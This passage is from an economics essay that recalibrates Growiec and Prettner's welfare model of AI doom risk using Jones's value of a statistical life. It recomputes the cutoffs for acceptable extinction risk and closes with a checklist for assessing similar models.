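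The model excludes lives worse than death by assumption. Consumption can't fall below 1, which Growiec and Prettner interpret as the subsistence level below which people die. They call non-negative utility essential because death has a utility of zero. Jones also sets the utility of death at zero, but his utility curve goes negative. The restriction is therefore needed only if one already assumes that no life is worse than death.

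### What a year of life is worth

The paper starts from "today's consumption level" but doesn't give the number. It can be inferred from the results, because starting consumption of 47,000 reproduces the baseline cutoffs for immediate extinction at γ = 1, 1.5 and 2 almost to the last printed digit. Readers can look for the input itself in the replication files for *The Economics of p(doom)*, which went online in May 2026.

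The figure of 47,000 is close to the average American's annual consumption in dollars. If it comes from there, the zero point is one dollar a year. The zero point can't be a realistic subsistence level, because even people living on a fiftieth of American consumption would have 940 times what they need to survive.

At γ = 1.5, the ratio u(C)/(u′(C)·C), which Jones sets at six, works out as

2(√C − 1) = 2(√47,000 − 1) ≈ 430.

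A year of life is thus worth about 430 years of consumption. With Jones's figures for consumption and remaining years, that implies about $690 million per statistical life instead of $10 million.

This makes the planner extremely cautious. People today already get 99.5% of the maximum flow utility from consumption, so the planner has almost nothing to gain from faster growth and nearly everything to lose from extinction.

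To match Jones's ratio of six, starting consumption has to be 16, since 2(√16 − 1) = 6. The zero point is then one-sixteenth of today's consumption. On a scale where today's flow utility is 6, the ceiling is 8, and the three values the planner needs are:

- W0 = 8/0.03 − 2/0.03875 = 215.1
- WA = 8/0.03 − 2/0.18 = 255.6
- B = 0, because doom still means extinction.

The acceptable risk is 40.5/255.6, or 15.8%, which is 57 times the published figure.

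| γ | Value of a year of life in the paper, in years of consumption | Published cutoff | Cutoff if a year of life is worth six years of consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that their results are extremely sensitive to risk aversion (γ). Much of that sensitivity comes from the value of life, which rises from 11 to 47,000 years of consumption as γ goes from 1 to 2. Jones avoids this by keeping the value of life at six years of consumption for every γ. With the value fixed this way, the cutoff still falls as γ rises, but by a factor of about eight instead of 40,000.

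The other baseline results also change when a year of life is worth six years of consumption. The planner accepts certain extinction after 63 years instead of 196, and a 68% chance of non-corrigibility instead of 1.2%. If the yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, using the paper's original units for the risk, the planner accepts a starting risk of about 0.3% a year.

The recalibration gives someone who lives on a fiftieth of American consumption a flow utility of about −6, which implausibly implies that their life is not worth living. Jones's curve has the same problem. Moving the zero point down to a fiftieth would fix this for them, but it would make a year of an average American's life worth 12 years of consumption and lower the cutoff to 8.8%. Using the ratio of about 4.5 from Jones's later paper would instead raise the cutoff to 20%. Readers can reasonably disagree about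 where in this range the cutoff lies, but 0.28% is far below it.

The paper's conclusion about spending depends much less on the value of life. Under log utility, the share of consumption the planner would give up to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction falls from 87.5% to 80%. At γ = 1.5 it is still 91%. After the recalibration, the paper therefore still supports trying to make AI safer, but it no longer supports rejecting any AI with more than a 0.28% risk.

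### Adding outcomes that people survive

Suppose doom is equally likely to mean extinction or life at half of today's consumption forever. In the recalibrated model, life at that consumption has a flow utility of 5.2 and that future is worth 172, so B is 86 and the acceptable risk is 40.5/169.4, or 24%. If survivors instead have a flow utility of −6, the negative of today's average, B is −100 and the acceptable risk is 11%.

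| What doom means | Cutoff with the paper's value of life | Cutoff with Jones's value of life |
|---|---|---|
| Always extinction | 0.28% | 16% |
| Half extinction, half life at half of today's consumption | 0.56% | 24% |
| Half extinction, half a life as bad as today's is good | 0.19% | 11% |
| Always life at half of today's consumption | 49% | 49% |

The last row is the same in both columns because the value of being alive cancels out, as it does for stagnation in Jones's model. With the paper's value of life, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to 49% if doom means certain poverty instead of certain extinction. Treating disempowerment as extinction therefore causes a larger error in this model than in Jones's, because the value of survival is so high here.

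The tree also has a branch in which transformative AI arrives but people stay in control, and Growiec and Prettner expect growth there to be faster than without the technology. But the welfare calculation compares AI takeover only with growth of 1.75%. A planner who could get some of AI's benefits without a takeover would have less reason to accept a takeover's risk of extinction. If AI under human control would raise growth to 5%, for example, W0 would be 230 and the recalibrated cutoff for extinction would fall from 16% to 9.9%.

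### The case for the published results

Growiec and Prettner present their analysis as conservative, because it leaves out some dangers from AI and uses optimistic growth rates. They include low values of γ partly to represent political leaders and technology executives who may be unusually willing to gamble. These are fair points, but they don't support valuing a year of life at 430 years of consumption.

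Growiec writes on LessWrong that seven journals rejected the paper without review before it was rejected on the basis of referees' reports. The referees complained that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. He replied that there are no past cases to measure, and that the central argument "doesn't actually rely on any specific probabilities", because even a very small risk justifies more spending on safety. The results mostly support him on spending. With a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a further 1% chance 50 years later, the planner with log utility would still give up 20% of consumption after the recalibration, down from 25%. None of the objections he quotes concerns the value of life, which changes the baseline cutoff far more than any issue the referees raised.

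The paper assumes that a takeover can't be reversed, which one referee called too absolute. It argues that AI would improve so much faster than people that people could never catch up. That is a reason to expect few reversals, but a model can still include a small chance of one. If people in the −6 state had a 1% yearly chance of returning to the future without AI, the 11% cutoff for the mixture would rise to 13%.

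A better defence of a very low cutoff is that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths, an intuition that Jones acknowledges many people share. His ratio of six reflects only risks to people's own lives, so it may miss whatever else they would lose if humanity ended. But to lower the recalibrated cutoff from 16% to 0.28%, extinction would have to be 57 times as bad as the loss of all the welfare people would otherwise have had. Anyone who believes that should state it as a moral judgement, so that readers can disagree with it.

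Growiec and Prettner suggest that society giving extra weight to extinction risk is like using a higher discount rate, and they test several rates. This can work for a risk that recurs every year. It can't represent extra concern about immediate extinction, since raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% leaves the published cutoff at 0.28%.

Growiec and Prettner also acknowledge that AI could reduce mortality, which would favour adopting it, but they don't calculate the effect. If AI lowered yearly mortality by half a percentage point and the planner counted the resulting larger population, the discount rate with AI would be 2.5%. The cutoff would then rise from 0.28% to 17% with the paper's value of life, and from 16% to 30% with Jones's. The omission matters most with the paper's value of life, because a planner who places such a high value on being alive should also place a high value on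 longer lives.

### Why a greater danger can weaken prevention

*The Economics of p(doom)* shows what an ideal planner would pay, but real societies spend far less. In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner offer one explanation, which starts from the difference between individual death and extinction.

Let m be the yearly chance that an individual dies and M the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct. A purely selfish person discounts the future at roughly m + M, because either event would end their consumption. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants discounts it only at M if births exactly replace deaths, because descendants would still benefit after an individual dies, but nobody would after extinction.

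Suppose m is 1% and people revise their estimate of M from 0.1% to 1%. The selfish person's discount rate rises from about 1.1% to 2%. The altruist's rate rises tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, and the weight they give to welfare a century from now falls from 90% to 37%. The higher estimate therefore makes both people less willing to pay now for distant benefits. The paper also considers people who value descendants only for the genes they share. For them, replacing each death with one birth offsets only part of the individual risk, because a child carries about half of each parent's genes.

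Growiec and Prettner allow one exception. If people believe a particular intervention will work, they can expect a lower risk afterwards, and their impatience falls again.

That exception is larger than it may sound. Suppose flow utility is constant at 6 and is discounted at 2% plus the yearly extinction risk. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points adds 13 units of welfare if the risk starts at 0.2%, but only 7 if it starts at 1%, because so much risk remains, which is the paradox. But halving the risk adds 13 units if it starts at 0.2% and 40 if it starts at 1%. A higher starting risk therefore weakens the case for small measures but strengthens the case for measures that remove a large share of the risk.

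The argument also implies that other models may count the risk of extinction twice. Growiec and Prettner say that the discount rate in *The Economics of p(doom)* may partly reflect fear of extinction. If it does, a calculation that uses this rate and also multiplies future welfare by the probability of survival includes the risk in both places.

### A checklist for other models

1. List the futures that the paper's definition of doom includes, and find the value that the equations give to each one.
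2. Calculate u(c)/(u′(c)·c) at today's consumption. If a year of life is worth much more or less than about four to six years of consumption, recalibrate the model and run it again.
3. Find the level of consumption at which flow utility is zero, and check whether many people live below it today. Check too whether the model allows any life to be worse than death.
4. Identify which event the cutoff applies to, what has to happen first, and by what date. Compare it only with forecasts of the same event.
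5. Check what the future without AI includes, such as other dangers and the benefits of less powerful AI.
6. Look for benefits other than consumption, especially longer lives, and check whether they change the discount rate.
7. Make sure that the discount rate doesn't already include a risk that the model counts separately.
8. Replace part of doom with a mild outcome that people survive, then with a terrible one, and see whether either changes the decision.
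9. Recompute at least one main result from the printed formulas, and compare the text with the tables.
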